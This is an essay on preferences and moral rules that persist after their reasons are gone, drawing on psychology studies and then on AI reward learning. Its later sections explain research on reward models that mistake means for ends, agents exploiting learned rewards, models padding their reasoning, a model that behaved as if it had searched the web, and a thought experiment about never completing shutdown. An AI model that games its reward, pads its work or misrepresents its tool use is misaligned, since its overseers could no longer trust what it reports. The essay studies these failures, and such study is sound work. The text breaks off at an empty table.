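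An aversion is often easier to work around than to remove. Bernstein found that rats with tumours developed a strong distaste for the food they had been eating while the tumour grew, and that they ate nearly twice as much when she offered them something else. Changing their food every three days also kept them eating more. Similarly, a person who can't face béarnaise can have another sauce. Bernstein thought that fussy eaters who become seriously ill are most at risk, because they may be willing to eat few other foods.

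## Moral rules applied where their reason is absent

Parents teach children not to hit people because hitting hurts. Years later, most of those children feel hitting is simply wrong, and some would feel uneasy about it even if nobody could get hurt. Moral convictions may persist where their reasons don't apply, much as Seligman's dislike of béarnaise sauce persisted although he knew the sauce had not made him ill.

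In *Nonconsequentialist decisions* (1994), the psychologist Jonathan Baron argued that people apply several common moral rules even where the reason for them is absent. Baron, a consequentialist, thinks people should choose whatever they expect to have the best consequences. Following a rule such as "do no harm" usually leads to that choice. But people also follow the rule when they themselves think breaking it would turn out better, which Baron calls overgeneralisation.

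The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made a similar argument in 2005. He described many moral convictions as heuristics, mental shortcuts that usually work but sometimes lead to mistakes. One of his examples is "do not knowingly cause a human death". A government that approves a new motorway knows that some people will die on it, yet few people think that building motorways is wrong. Sunstein did not recommend giving up these shortcuts, because people who judged every case from scratch might make more mistakes, particularly when their own interests were involved.

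### How a rule becomes separated from its reason

Baron compares moral rules with a formula from geometry. Pupils learn that the area of a parallelogram is its base times its height, and some then use the formula on other shapes that look similar. The formula works for a parallelogram because one can rearrange the shape into a rectangle. A trapezium can't be rearranged in the same way, so a pupil who remembers the reason for the formula won't use it there.

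Moral rules often start more casually than formulas. A parent who sees a child twisting his little brother's arm says "don't hurt people" to protect the brother, without considering whether the rule should also cover vaccines or fuel taxes. Baron suggests that parents are more likely to give such a lesson after a child has done harm than after a child has failed to help, so children may hear much more about harmful acts than harmful omissions. Children then become attached to the rule because other people care whether they follow it, and perhaps because humans have evolved to accept what others teach them. Baron admits that researchers still need direct evidence about how this happens.

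If he is right, the reason for the rule may never have been the child's own. The parent wanted the child to obey in order to protect the brother, so the parent's preference was derived. The child may have accepted from the start that hurting people is wrong, for no further reason. In that case the child's preference is original, like a taste for sweet things, even though it came from the parent's derived one. A rule can therefore outlive its reason by passing from one person to another, even if nobody forgets the reason.

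Baron's own example is "an eye for an eye". It began as a reform that limited revenge and so stopped feuds from escalating. He thinks people overgeneralise it when they punish a company for a death caused by a vaccine it made without negligence. In one of his studies with Ilana Ritov, people set a penalty for a company whose product had injured someone. In one version they were told that a higher penalty would lead to safer products, and in another that it would drive the product off the market and leave only less safe ones. Most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty in both. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson explains results like this more charitably. Judges and jurors know that their job is to decide what a defendant deserves and that legislators and regulators deal with incentives, so they may have ignored the penalty's effects because they thought those were someone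 else's responsibility.

### Vaccinating a child

Baron's main example is *omission bias*, the tendency to prefer harm from inaction to equal or smaller harm from action. People usually have good reasons to judge harmful acts more severely than harmful omissions. Someone who does harm by acting usually intended it and made an effort, while someone who fails to prevent harm may not have known about it. But these differences disappear when one person knows the consequences of both options and has to choose between them.

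Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students to consider a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine prevents the disease completely, but its side effects kill some children, who are not necessarily the ones the disease would have killed. The students had to say how high the vaccine's death rate could be before the government should refuse to make it compulsory.

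A vaccine that killed up to 9 children in 10,000 would still save lives overall, but only 9 per cent of the students accepted a rate that high. Another 57 per cent set a limit between 1 and 8, and 23 per cent would accept no deaths from the vaccine. The rest gave no usable answer. A government that set its limit at 5 would reject a vaccine that killed 6 children in 10,000, and 4 more children in 10,000 would die as a result.

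Some students objected to compulsion, and others thought it wrong to cause some children's deaths in order to save more. Neither objection applies to a parent who is deciding about one child. The vaccine endangers the same child that it protects, so the parent isn't sacrificing anyone for somebody else's benefit. Ritov and Baron gave this choice to another 28 students, 24 of whom gave usable answers. The highest vaccine death rate these students would accept averaged about 5.5 in 10,000 for vaccinating their own child and about 5.8 for supporting a compulsory law, a difference that was not statistically significant. A principle against sacrificing some people for others can't explain the reluctance, at least in the parent's choice.

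Students who explained themselves often mentioned responsibility. One wrote that they would feel more responsible if their child died from the vaccine than from the flu, and added "sounds strange, I know". Baron reports that a simple argument largely eliminated the bias. People were asked what they would want if they were the child, who would surely prefer a 5 in 10,000 chance of dying to a 10 in 10,000 one. The bias therefore seems easier to correct than Seligman's dislike of the sauce. But the argument makes it obvious which answer the experimenter considers right, so some people may have given that answer without being persuaded.

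### How common omission bias is

Estimates of omission bias vary greatly with the question asked. Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) gave people a choice between a treatment with a 15 per cent risk of death and leaving a disease untreated, with a 20 per cent risk. People refused the treatment to avoid being responsible for a death in only 13 per cent of cases. Ritov and Baron's students had to choose a number from a scale, and some may have picked one near the middle just because it looked reasonable.

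Open-ended questions can produce far more extreme results. Ritov and Baron told 40 students that a vaccine would kill 10 in 100,000 children and asked how deadly the flu would have to be before they would use the vaccine. The average answer was 2,584 in 100,000, more than 250 times the risk from the vaccine. A few enormous answers can greatly raise an average, so this figure may not reflect a typical student's answer.

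People also show the bias when they judge somebody else's behaviour. Baron describes a story about a tennis player called John, who knows that his opponent is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In the other, he is about to recommend the dressing when his opponent chooses it himself, and John says nothing. John has the same intention in both. Ten of 33 people thought he behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, and the other 23 saw no difference.

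Later researchers have confirmed this pattern in moral judgements. FORRT's replication atlas, *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, lists one replication of an experiment from Spranca and colleagues' paper. Jamison and colleagues ran it in 2020 with 313 people and again found that people judged harmful acts more immoral than harmful omissions. *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2021) combines 49 results from 21 samples. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.77. The effect was stronger for judgements of morality and blame than for decisions, and there were some signs that journals had published positive results more readily than negative ones.

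This leaves more doubt about vaccination, which involves a decision. Connolly and Reb (2003), in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, found that few people mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices, and concluded that there was no convincing evidence that a general omission bias matters much in these decisions. That may be too strong, since people often can't say what influenced them, and a student who talks about responsibility may be thinking of the difference between acting and not acting. But other studies also count against a general rule of "when in doubt, do nothing". Baron and Ritov, in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, discuss research in which people sometimes preferred harmful acts to harmful omissions, and an alternative theory that people favour whatever is normal.

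Studies of real vaccinations have trouble separating cause from effect. Asch, Baron and colleagues (1994), in *Omission Bias and Pertussis Vaccination*, sent a survey to 200 subscribers to a magazine that had published articles for and against the whooping-cough vaccine. Baron reports that mothers who showed omission bias were more resistant to vaccination. *When taking action means accepting responsibility* describes a similar pattern among parents, who seemed to expect more blame if a vaccine caused harm. The bias could have made these parents reluctant, but a parent who has already refused a vaccine also has a motive to believe that harm from inaction is less serious. In a survey about COVID boosters, *Messaging to Reduce Booster Hesitancy among the Fully Vaccinated*, people who planned to get the booster at once were much more likely than others to expect greater regret from skipping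 it and falling ill. The regret people expect seems to depend partly on what they already intend to do.

### Pretend violence

People may also dislike a harmful act without having any rule in mind. Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in *Simulating Murder* (2012), tested whether an act can upset people even when they know that it will do no harm. They recruited 108 volunteers and asked some of them to perform five pretend acts of violence:

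- smash a man's shin with a hammer, when he had a plastic pipe under a false trouser leg;
- smash a rubber hand with a rock;
- fire a replica handgun into his face;
- draw a rubber knife across his throat;
- smack a lifelike baby doll against a table.

The experimenter told the first group each time that the act was pretend and would hurt nobody. A second group watched another person do the same things. A third group performed harmless acts that took similar physical effort, such as hammering an imaginary nail or slicing a cardboard loaf.

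The researchers measured how strongly the volunteers' blood vessels resisted blood flow. This resistance rises when the vessels tighten under unpleasant stress. The table gives each group's average change from its resting level, on the researchers' scale.

| Group | While contemplating the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Performed pretend violence | 75 | 47 |
| Watched pretend violence | 34 | 10 |
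| Performed harmless acts | 29 | −28 |

The groups differed before anyone had acted. While the volunteers thought about the first act, resistance rose by about 90 in those who were going to perform the violence and by about 30 in each of the other groups.

If the volunteers were upset only because they imagined the man in pain, watching the act should have been as stressful as performing it. Cushman and colleagues therefore think that people come to dislike the act itself. They draw on the psychologist James Blair's suggestion that children gradually come to find hitting distressing because it is often followed by another person's crying, which distresses them. This learning would leave a stored evaluation of the act, which could explain why the volunteers reacted although they knew the knife was rubber.

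The volunteers may instead have disliked seeing themselves as attackers, or worried about how they looked to the experimenter. Slicing a cardboard loaf raises neither concern. Those who watched the violence reported at least as much distress as those who performed it, so the difference appeared only in the bodily measure. The researchers also excluded 33 volunteers from the analysis of that measure, mostly because of faulty equipment or readings. A further experiment could ask people to commit pretend violence with an unfamiliar movement, such as turning a dial that supposedly released poison gas. The dial should cause little stress if the reaction comes from past experience with the movement, but about as much as the knife if people dislike being the attacker.

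Cushman and colleagues also found that volunteers whose resistance rose more were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several in imaginary dilemmas. The correlation was −0.32 among 71 people, so the bodily reaction accounted for about a tenth of the differences between their answers. But in an earlier study they found nearly the same correlation, −0.31 among 51 people, when the stressful task was counting backwards in sevens. This suggests that people who react strongly to any kind of stress, not just violence, are more reluctant to approve of killing. Performing the pretend violence did not change how people answered the dilemmas afterwards.

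### Values for actions and values for outcomes

In 2013 Fiery Cushman proposed a general theory of such cases. He suggested that people evaluate a choice both by judging the outcome they expect and by using a value they have stored for that kind of action, based on how such actions turned out before. Researchers draw the same distinction between recalculated and stored values in rats.

Cushman used stored values to explain a well-known puzzle. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people. Most people would flip a switch to send it onto another track, where it will kill one person, but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. Either act kills one person and saves five, so they can't be judging only by the number of deaths. Pushing people has usually led to tears, anger and punishment, while flipping switches has mostly turned lights on, so pushing has a much worse stored value.

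This kind of learning can also leave people too calm about causing harm. Cushman and colleagues point out that signing an order for torture, or pressing a button that drops a bomb, involves no movement that people associate with someone's pain. A person may know exactly what the order will do and still feel little reluctance to sign it.

Miller and Cushman (2013), in *Aversive for Me, Wrong for You*, apply the idea to judgements about other people. They argue that people condemn violence partly because they would find it unpleasant to act violently themselves. Psychologists had mostly attributed this condemnation to sympathy for the victim.

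The theory doesn't easily explain the students' reluctance to vaccinate. An injection may make a child cry for a minute, but few people associate vaccination with serious harm, and the students talked about responsibility. They were probably following something more like Baron's rule against causing harm. The difference matters for correcting such reactions, because an argument changed many people's answers about the vaccine, while the volunteers with the rubber knife reacted even though they already had all the information they needed.

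### Greene and Railton on moral intuitions

A moral intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without conscious reasoning. If many intuitions come from stored evaluations, the history of an intuition may affect how much people should trust it. Lillehammer (2011), in *The Epistemology of Ethical Intuitions*, describes the philosopher Peter Singer's sceptical proposal to set aside intuitions about particular cases and start from moral axioms that are as close to self-evident as possible. Lillehammer points out that philosophers have traditionally used "intuition" to include the grasp of self-evident axioms, so Singer doesn't avoid intuitions altogether.

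Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher, defended a more limited scepticism in 2014. He compares the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and usually good, but only for the kinds of picture they were designed to take. He argues that moral intuitions, similarly, work well only where trial and error has shaped them, through personal experience, culture or natural selection, and that it would take a miracle for them to work well on a problem that is new to all three. He therefore advises people to rely more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. Deciding whether to use a vaccine that kills a few children in every 10,000 but saves more seems to be such a problem, since nobody can learn about risks that small from personal experience.

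The philosopher Peter Railton, also writing in 2014, doubts that intuitions are as rigid as Greene's comparison implies. He cites research suggesting that animals and people constantly learn about the risks and benefits around them, and that people's feelings can reflect this learning before they can put it into words. He applies this to a story about a brother and sister who secretly have sex once, use contraception and come to no harm. Many people condemn the pair but can't say why, and psychologists have taken this as evidence that they have no good reason for the reaction. Railton replies that the two took a serious risk with their relationship. If they had played Russian roulette and survived, nobody would conclude that playing had been all right.

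He also suggests that people who refuse to push the stranger may be responding to what pushing would reveal about a person. Someone who could readily throw a bystander in front of a trolley might be a dangerous neighbour. The refusal would then reflect what people know about one another, and not only a dislike of pushing. But this doesn't establish that pushing would be wrong, since a person who is less trustworthy than most may still do the right thing on one occasion.

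Greene and Railton agree that good intuitions come from relevant experience, but disagree about how well intuitions adapt to new or unusual facts. Experiments can test this by changing one fact at a time, as Ritov and Baron did in their vaccine study. The table shows the highest death rates per 10,000 that students would accept, on average.

| What the students learned | For their own child | For a compulsory law |
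|---|---|---|
| The vaccine has fatal side effects | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| Only some children are susceptible to the side effects, and no test is available | 4.4 | 4.6 |
| The same, with a body chemical named as the cause | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| The vaccine has no side effects but sometimes fails to prevent flu | 7.1 | 6.8 |

The middle rows support Greene. Nobody could find out which children were susceptible, and the overall risk was the same as before, so the information should have made no difference. It is normally sensible to find out more before acting, and the students seem to have felt this even though there was nothing more to find out. Naming the chemical was equally useless, but it made them even more reluctant.

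Another result fits Railton better. In some of the first experiment's questions, the vaccine would kill only children whom the flu would have killed anyway. The share of students who accepted the highest risk rose from 9 to 47 per cent, and 68 per cent accepted a higher risk than before. This difference is important under many moral theories, because the vaccine no longer kills any child who would otherwise have lived. The students responded to it, so they weren't just reacting to the thought of a deadly injection.

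Lillehammer himself thinks that an intuition deserves some trust if people would still have reason to accept it once they understood its causes, and that a good many intuitions would pass this test. He adds that the question is partly ethical. Psychologists can show that physical contact makes people less willing to kill one person to save five, but they can't show by experiment whether the contact matters morally.

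### What the rule is a shortcut to

This creates a difficulty for Sunstein, because we can call a rule a shortcut only if we know what it is a shortcut to. Researchers can check people's probability estimates against statistics or logic, but they have no similar check for moral judgements. A *deontologist*, someone who thinks that certain acts are wrong even if they would have the best consequences, can say that the rule against killing was never a shortcut to anything. On this view, killing the stranger is wrong because it wrongs him, and the rule is a direct statement of that wrong.

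Sunstein acknowledged that a deontologist could reverse his argument and call consequentialism a shortcut, since aiming at good consequences usually, but not always, leads people to respect one another's rights. He tried to avoid the dispute by assuming only that consequences matter to some extent, which most deontologists accept. The legal scholar Matthew Adler replied that this assumption is too weak, because someone can accept it and still think that fairness or a duty not to kill matters more. To show that such a person is mistaken, Sunstein would need to assume that consequences sometimes outweigh those considerations, which is much more controversial.

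One of Baron's studies shows why the difference matters. He and Julie Jurney asked people about a 100 per cent tax on petrol, and 39 per cent said they would vote for it. Of those who would vote against it, 48 per cent thought the tax would do more good than harm. Baron counts these voters as examples of overgeneralisation. But 85 per cent of them said the tax was unfair, and they may care about fairness for its own sake. They would vote against the tax even though they expected it to do good overall, so it is hard to say that they had lost sight of the reason for their rule.

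Baron has a more ambitious reply, which starts by asking what reason anyone has to encourage others to follow a moral rule. To avoid arguing in a circle, he sets aside people's existing moral convictions, leaving their other goals, including concern for themselves and others. He argues that a rule treating harmful omissions as seriously as harmful acts serves those goals better than a rule against harmful acts alone, because it also leads people to help one another. For example, a child who could die of flu has good reason to want her parents to follow it. Baron accepts that a rule specifically against harmful acts would make sense if people cared about the difference between acts and omissions apart from their moral beliefs, but he doubts that they do.

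A deontologist will object that setting moral convictions aside decides the question in advance. If all that remains is what people want, the best rules will naturally be those that get people what they want. Baron could answer that a deontologist who appeals to intuitions about particular cases also assumes what needs proving, since the reliability of those intuitions is in dispute. Both objections are fair, and evidence about how people learned their rules can't settle the dispute.

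Psychologists can still find out whether a particular person's rule is derived, much as they could with the grocer's love of money. A woman who refuses to lie only because lies destroy trust should not object to a lie that she agrees could not affect anyone's trust. But her reaction would not show whether the lie is wrong.

### Whether to break a good rule

Even people who agree that a rule is a means to good consequences may disagree about whether to break it when the reason for it is absent. The philosophers J. J. C. Smart and R. M. Hare were both utilitarians, like Mill, but they gave opposite advice.

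In a 1956 article, Smart describes a dying man on a desert island who asks his only companion to give his gold to a jockey club. The companion promises, but after getting home he gives the gold to a hospital that badly needs a new X-ray machine. Nobody else knows about the promise, so breaking it can't weaken anyone's confidence in promises. Smart thought the companion did the right thing. He thought people should follow a rule that gives the best results in 99 cases out of 100 when they are in a hurry or can't trust themselves to be impartial. But he calls it *rule worship* when someone follows the rule despite knowing that this is the hundredth case, because the person is treating a useful tool as an idol.

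In a 1981 book, Hare divided moral thinking into two levels. At the critical level, people consider the facts and everyone's interests impartially, and choose the principles that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. At the intuitive level, which they use most of the time, they follow those principles without working everything out again. An archangel with perfect knowledge and no selfishness would need only the critical level. Humans also need the intuitive level because they have too little time and information, and easily persuade themselves that what suits them is right. Baron illustrates this last point, taken from Hare, with someone who thinks most extramarital affairs are wrong and must decide whether their own would be an exception.

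Suppose someone faces 100 decisions under Smart's rule, and breaking it would be better in only one. They recognise that exception but also mistake three of the other 99 cases for exceptions, so they break the rule four times and are right only once. If the three bad decisions lose more than the good one gains, they would do better never to break the rule, even though each decision to break it seems justified when they make it.

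Smart rules out these three mistakes by assuming that the person knows the consequences and can trust their own impartiality. Hare could agree that breaking the promise would be right in that case, but he would still want the companion to find it very hard. He thought that good principles should be more than rules of thumb, and that people with a sound moral upbringing would feel guilty about breaking them. Such people will sometimes follow a rule when they shouldn't, but Hare accepted this in order to have people who reliably follow it when they should. Mill had a similar reason for wanting people to love virtue for itself.

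Bernard Williams, a critic of utilitarianism, doubted that people could keep Hare's two levels apart. A woman who reflects that her horror of lying is merely a useful habit may find it harder to feel horrified afterwards. If the feeling survives only while she doesn't examine it, Hare's critical thinking could undermine the attachment it is used to justify. Many people do manage something similar, though. Doctors know why they have a rule against treating their own families and can still feel strongly that they shouldn't break it.

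Baron thinks the answer depends partly on who is deciding and how. A government committee on vaccines has months to work, good data and members who can point out each other's mistakes, so it comes closer to Smart's conditions than most people ever do. A mistake by the committee could also kill many people, so careful calculation is worth the effort. Someone considering an affair has a strong interest in one answer and probably can't ask the people who would object.

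## Machines that learn a person's means as ends

A child can learn a rule from a parent without learning what the rule is for, and a computer program that learns a person's goals from their choices can make a similar mistake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. If she likes vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. But if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, her preference is derived, and the assistant would do better to look for a healthier ice cream.

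Suppose Alice eats vegetables for her health, but the assistant records that she likes them. If her doctor tells her that vegetables do nothing for her condition, she can order ice cream that evening. The assistant has no record of the belief behind her choice, so it will keep serving vegetables until someone corrects it.

### How a program infers goals from choices

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much *reward* as possible. The reward is a number attached to each state the agent can be in. Since it is hard to write down numbers that capture what people want, researchers often use another program, called a reward model, to estimate these numbers from people's choices.

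In the usual method, a person watches two short clips of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. The reward model gives each moment a number, and training adjusts these numbers until the clips' totals predict the person's choices. If the first clip's total is A and the second's is B, the method assumes that the person picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^−(A − B)). Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a two-point lead for the first clip gives 88 per cent.

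When people choose between two clips, they consider what each clip will lead to as well as what happens in it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a chess player who cares only about winning. Shown two clips from unfinished games, the player will often choose the one in which the opponent loses a queen, because that usually leads to a win. A reward model that ignores the rest of the game will treat capturing queens as something the player values in itself.

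The model has confused reward with value. The reward of a state is what it is worth in itself, while its *value* is that reward plus whatever the state is expected to lead to. For the chess player, capturing a queen has no reward but a high value. If Alice dislikes vegetables, eating them has a negative reward and, if they keep her healthy, a high value. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward *conflates* the two if it is a mixture of them:

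learned reward = (1 − β) × reward + β × value

The degree of conflation is β, which is above 0 and at most 1. When β is 1, the program treats value as if it were reward. The definition ignores differences of scale and any constant added to every state, because neither changes which behaviour earns the most reward.

### Staying at the means

Even a little conflation can be disastrous, though it might seem harmless or even useful because it rewards the agent for doing what a sensible person would do on the way to the goal. Marklund and colleagues show this with a three-state example.

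The agent begins in a start state, where it earns nothing. Each time it tries to leave, it has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the means, where it loses 1 point. From there it can either stay, losing another point at every step, or go on to the end, where it gains 100 points and returns to the start. Leaving the start takes 100 steps on average, so a full cycle averages 102. The agent earns a net 99 points per cycle, or about 0.97 per step, which is the highest average it can achieve.

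Suppose the reward model scores the start and the end correctly but wrongly gives 5 points for the means. A full cycle then appears to earn 105 points, or about 1.03 per step.

| What the agent does | Learned reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the start | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps completing the cycle | 1.03 | 0.97 |
| Goes to the means and stays there | 5 | −1 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward will go to the means and stay there, which is the worst thing it could do. It will do this even though the reward model rates the end 20 times as highly as the means. Even a reward of 1 point for the means would keep the agent there, since cycling would then appear to yield only 0.99 points per step.

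The model could easily make this mistake because the means has such a high value. The agent spends an average of 100 steps earning nothing to get there from the start, while the best policy earns 0.97 per step overall. Compared with being at the start, being at the means is therefore worth about 97 points more, and being at the end about 99 more. The means and the end have almost the same value, although their rewards are −1 and 100. The agent gets trapped even if value makes up only a little over 2 per cent of the learned reward.

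### What the theorems prove

Marklund and colleagues prove that any degree of conflation, however small, will make the agent in this example stay at the means if the end is rewarding enough and the start is hard enough to leave.

They also prove that the usual way of learning from choices can completely conflate value with reward. Suppose people compare one-step clips that begin in the same state, and tend to pick the one that ends in the higher-value state. The program assumes that they are judging reward. Given unlimited comparisons covering all the states, it will learn each state's value, plus a constant, as the reward.

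A third theorem combines these results to show that if a program learns from such choices in the three-state example, the agent it trains will stay at the means. With a 1 in 100 chance of leaving the start, this happens whenever the end gives more than about 1.01 points. Longer clips would teach the program a mixture of reward and value, but Marklund and colleagues say the outcome would be just as bad.

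They identify two conditions that make slight conflation so dangerous:

- The agent can't often return to the states with high reward.
- The agent can often return to some state that has high value but much less reward than average.

If the agent had an even chance of leaving the start at each step, a cycle would take only four steps, and the first condition would no longer hold. With the same mistaken 5 points for the means, cycling would appear to earn about 26 points per step and staying only 5, so the agent would still do the right thing.

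Marklund and colleagues think both conditions could hold for an AI therapist treating obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion, such as hand-washing, for a minute at first and then for longer. A program that learned from therapists' choices might come to treat each short period of resistance as good in itself. A cured patient leaves and provides no more of these periods, so the program could get the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise forever. The company would presumably notice and correct this, but the program might then treat some other means as an end.

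They also suggest an unusual reason an AI system might avoid being shut down. If people want the system to shut down, each step towards shutdown has high value. A system that had learned to treat those steps as rewarding might keep taking them and never shut down. Like the therapist example, this is a thought experiment.

### What they leave open

The theorems about staying at the means apply only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise much more widely, but they leave a general theorem for future work. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems, whose learned rewards are unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. The theorem about learning from choices is more general, but it assumes unlimited data and people who know the true value of every state.

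The results also depend on the agent's patience. Marklund and colleagues assume that it maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, but many agents *discount* later rewards, multiplying them by a number γ below 1 for each step of delay. In the example, the learned reward at the means is 5. If γ is 0.9, an agent that has reached the means values staying there forever at 50 points and moving on at about 102, so it moves on. If γ is 0.99, staying is worth 500 and moving on about 203, so it stays. A less patient agent can therefore do better by the person's standard, though it would neglect goals that take a long time to reach.

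### The agent on the ladder

One agent got stuck in this way in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player moves through chambers collecting keys, diamonds and other items. To get the first key, the player has to go down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a final ladder. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), an agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once every half a million steps.

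In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on this game and eight others without showing them the score. The agents relied on a reward model trained on choices between 1.7-second clips. When the researchers stopped updating the model and trained a new agent on it, the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. Marklund and colleagues describe a video in which the agent climbs to the top of a ladder, where the predicted reward is high, and stays there instead of getting the key.

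This fits the three-state example well, but human foresight may not have caused it. In most of the experiments, a program chose between the clips according to the points scored in them. The unchanging reward model came from the best of several runs, and the experiments with human judges seem to have had only one run each, so a program probably chose between the clips for this model too. Ibarz and colleagues blame imprecise timing. A clip in which the agent earns points also shows the moments just before, and the model may have learned to reward those moments as well.

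Their experiments with human judges are better evidence that people's choices can mislead a reward model. The judges in Pong and Breakout cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In other games, judges favoured clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This created what the researchers call "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour.

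Ibarz and colleagues found that agents kept exploiting the reward model only when the researchers stopped updating it. If updates continued, judges could rate the behaviour lower once it became common. This remedy depends on the judges noticing that the agent has stopped making progress, which is easier in an Atari game than in a long course of therapy.

### Rewarding steps of reasoning

More recent tests with language models involve a similar problem. Rewarding a model for the right answer to a mathematics problem gives it little information about which steps helped, so researchers also use process reward models, which score each step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that if these scores favour steps that merely look plausible, the language model may learn to sound correct while becoming less reliable.

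Adding up the scores also rewards longer solutions. If each step scores 0.8, a three-step solution scores 2.4 and a ten-step solution scores 8, even if the extra steps achieve nothing. In *Stop Summation* (2025), one model trained on summed scores learned to keep thinking without solving the problem. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models also padded their solutions with extra steps under some scoring methods, but put everything into a single step under another.

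One remedy is to use the lowest score among the remaining steps instead of the sum. Both solutions above would then earn 0.8, so padding would gain nothing, and one bad step would lower the whole solution's score. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that this substantially reduces the problem.

A similar mistake affected a widely used product, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 model. OpenAI says, in a passage Jayjader quoted on a forum, that a training bug rewarded the model for superficial use of web tools. The model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. Searching is normally a means to a better answer, but the bug rewarded the model for appearing to search.

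In all these cases, the training rewarded the means directly. The cases are good evidence that modern systems will pursue a rewarded means at the expense of the end, but they don't test whether a program that learns from people's choices will mistake a person's means for ends.

### A bonus that does no harm

Rewarding progress can greatly speed up learning, and there is a safe way to do it. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on the research, describes an agent riding a bicycle towards a goal worth 100 points. The agent loses 1 point for each step it takes. If the designer adds 3 points for every step towards the goal, the agent gains 2 points by stepping forward and loses 1 by stepping back, so it can go back and forth forever, gaining a point each time. In a 1998 experiment, an agent with a similar bonus rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

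The designer can prevent this by also taking away 3 points for every step back. Going forward and back then costs 2 points, as it did without the bonus. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, generalised this solution. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds a bonus whenever the agent moves from s to the next state s′:

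bonus = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential the agent gains on entering a state cancels out when it leaves. Over n steps, the discounted bonuses add up to γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state). With discounting, the first term shrinks towards zero as the steps continue, leaving only −Φ(first state). This is the same whatever the agent does, so the bonus can't change which behaviour is best. Without discounting, the bonuses around any closed loop add up to zero.

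In the three-state example, the designer could give the means a potential of 5 and the other states 0. Without discounting, the agent would gain 5 points on reaching the means and lose 5 on leaving, with no bonus for staying. It would still lose 1 point for each step it stayed, so it would move on. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make the best behaviour worse in some environments.

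Value itself makes an excellent potential, because the bonus then shows immediately whether a move was good. Value does harm when the agent receives it again at every step it stays in the same place. A designer adding a bonus to a known reward can avoid this, but a program learning from Alice's choices isn't told which part of her preference is the reward and which is the bonus.

### Judging actions instead of states

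People may judge a clip by how well the agent acted rather than by how good its situation was. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) studies what happens if they do. The *advantage* of an action is how much worse it is than the best action available in the same state, so the best action scores 0 and worse actions score below 0.

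A program that learned these scores exactly could use them as rewards without harm. In the three-state example, moving on from the means would score 0 and staying would score about −1.97, so the agent would have no reason to stay. This account predicts the same choices as Marklund and Van Roy's when two clips are equally long, begin in the same state, and involve no randomness. The danger therefore depends partly on whether the program attaches the reward to being in a state or to taking a particular action there.

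Small errors can bring the problem back. If the program overestimated the score for staying at the means by 2 points, staying would earn slightly more than moving on. Knox and colleagues predicted that an agent would avoid finishing a task whenever some loop had a positive total score, and would otherwise try to finish. They compared agents that used the learned scores as rewards with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each state. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grids, and the prediction was right about which did better in 73 of those 75.

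They also suggest that early chatbots did well despite this confusion because their training treated each reply as a separate decision, so a chatbot could not collect later rewards by repeating a loop of actions. That protection would disappear if developers used the same learned rewards to train a system over a long series of actions.

### Separating ends from means

Marklund and Van Roy propose that the program estimate reward and value separately. It would assume that people judge a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state it ends in. If two clips end in the same state, that value cancels out, and any remaining preference must come from the rewards along the way. To learn whether Alice likes vegetables, the assistant could ask her to choose between a week of vegetables and a week of ice cream that would leave her equally healthy. This is the same kind of test as guaranteeing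 the grocer's care for life to see whether he still wants to save.

The test used a grid of 25 squares and two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One of them falsely believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the other side, and therefore valued the other corners too. The two made different choices, but the program recovered the same goal from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons between pairs of clips to bring its typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it learned faster when both clips in a pair ended in the same square.

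The method can therefore recover an end even when the person is wrong about the means. But the simulated people chose exactly as the method assumes, apart from random variation, and their goal depended only on where the robot was. Alice's health may not show in a clip of her dinner, and she may not believe that the two weeks would leave her equally healthy. The supporting theorem also assumes that people expect the effects of each clip to fade eventually, so it doesn't cover some choices with permanent consequences.

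## When acting on a stored evaluation is safe

A preference can lose its reason without doing harm. The retired grocer saves money he will never need and enjoys it, while a patient who has come to dislike rice during chemotherapy may lose weight she cannot spare. The table compares the six cases on the factors that affect how much harm such a preference does.

| Case | Was the link ever true? | Does the agent know it has failed? | Does correcting experience arrive? | What does the error cost? |
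|---|---|---|---|---|
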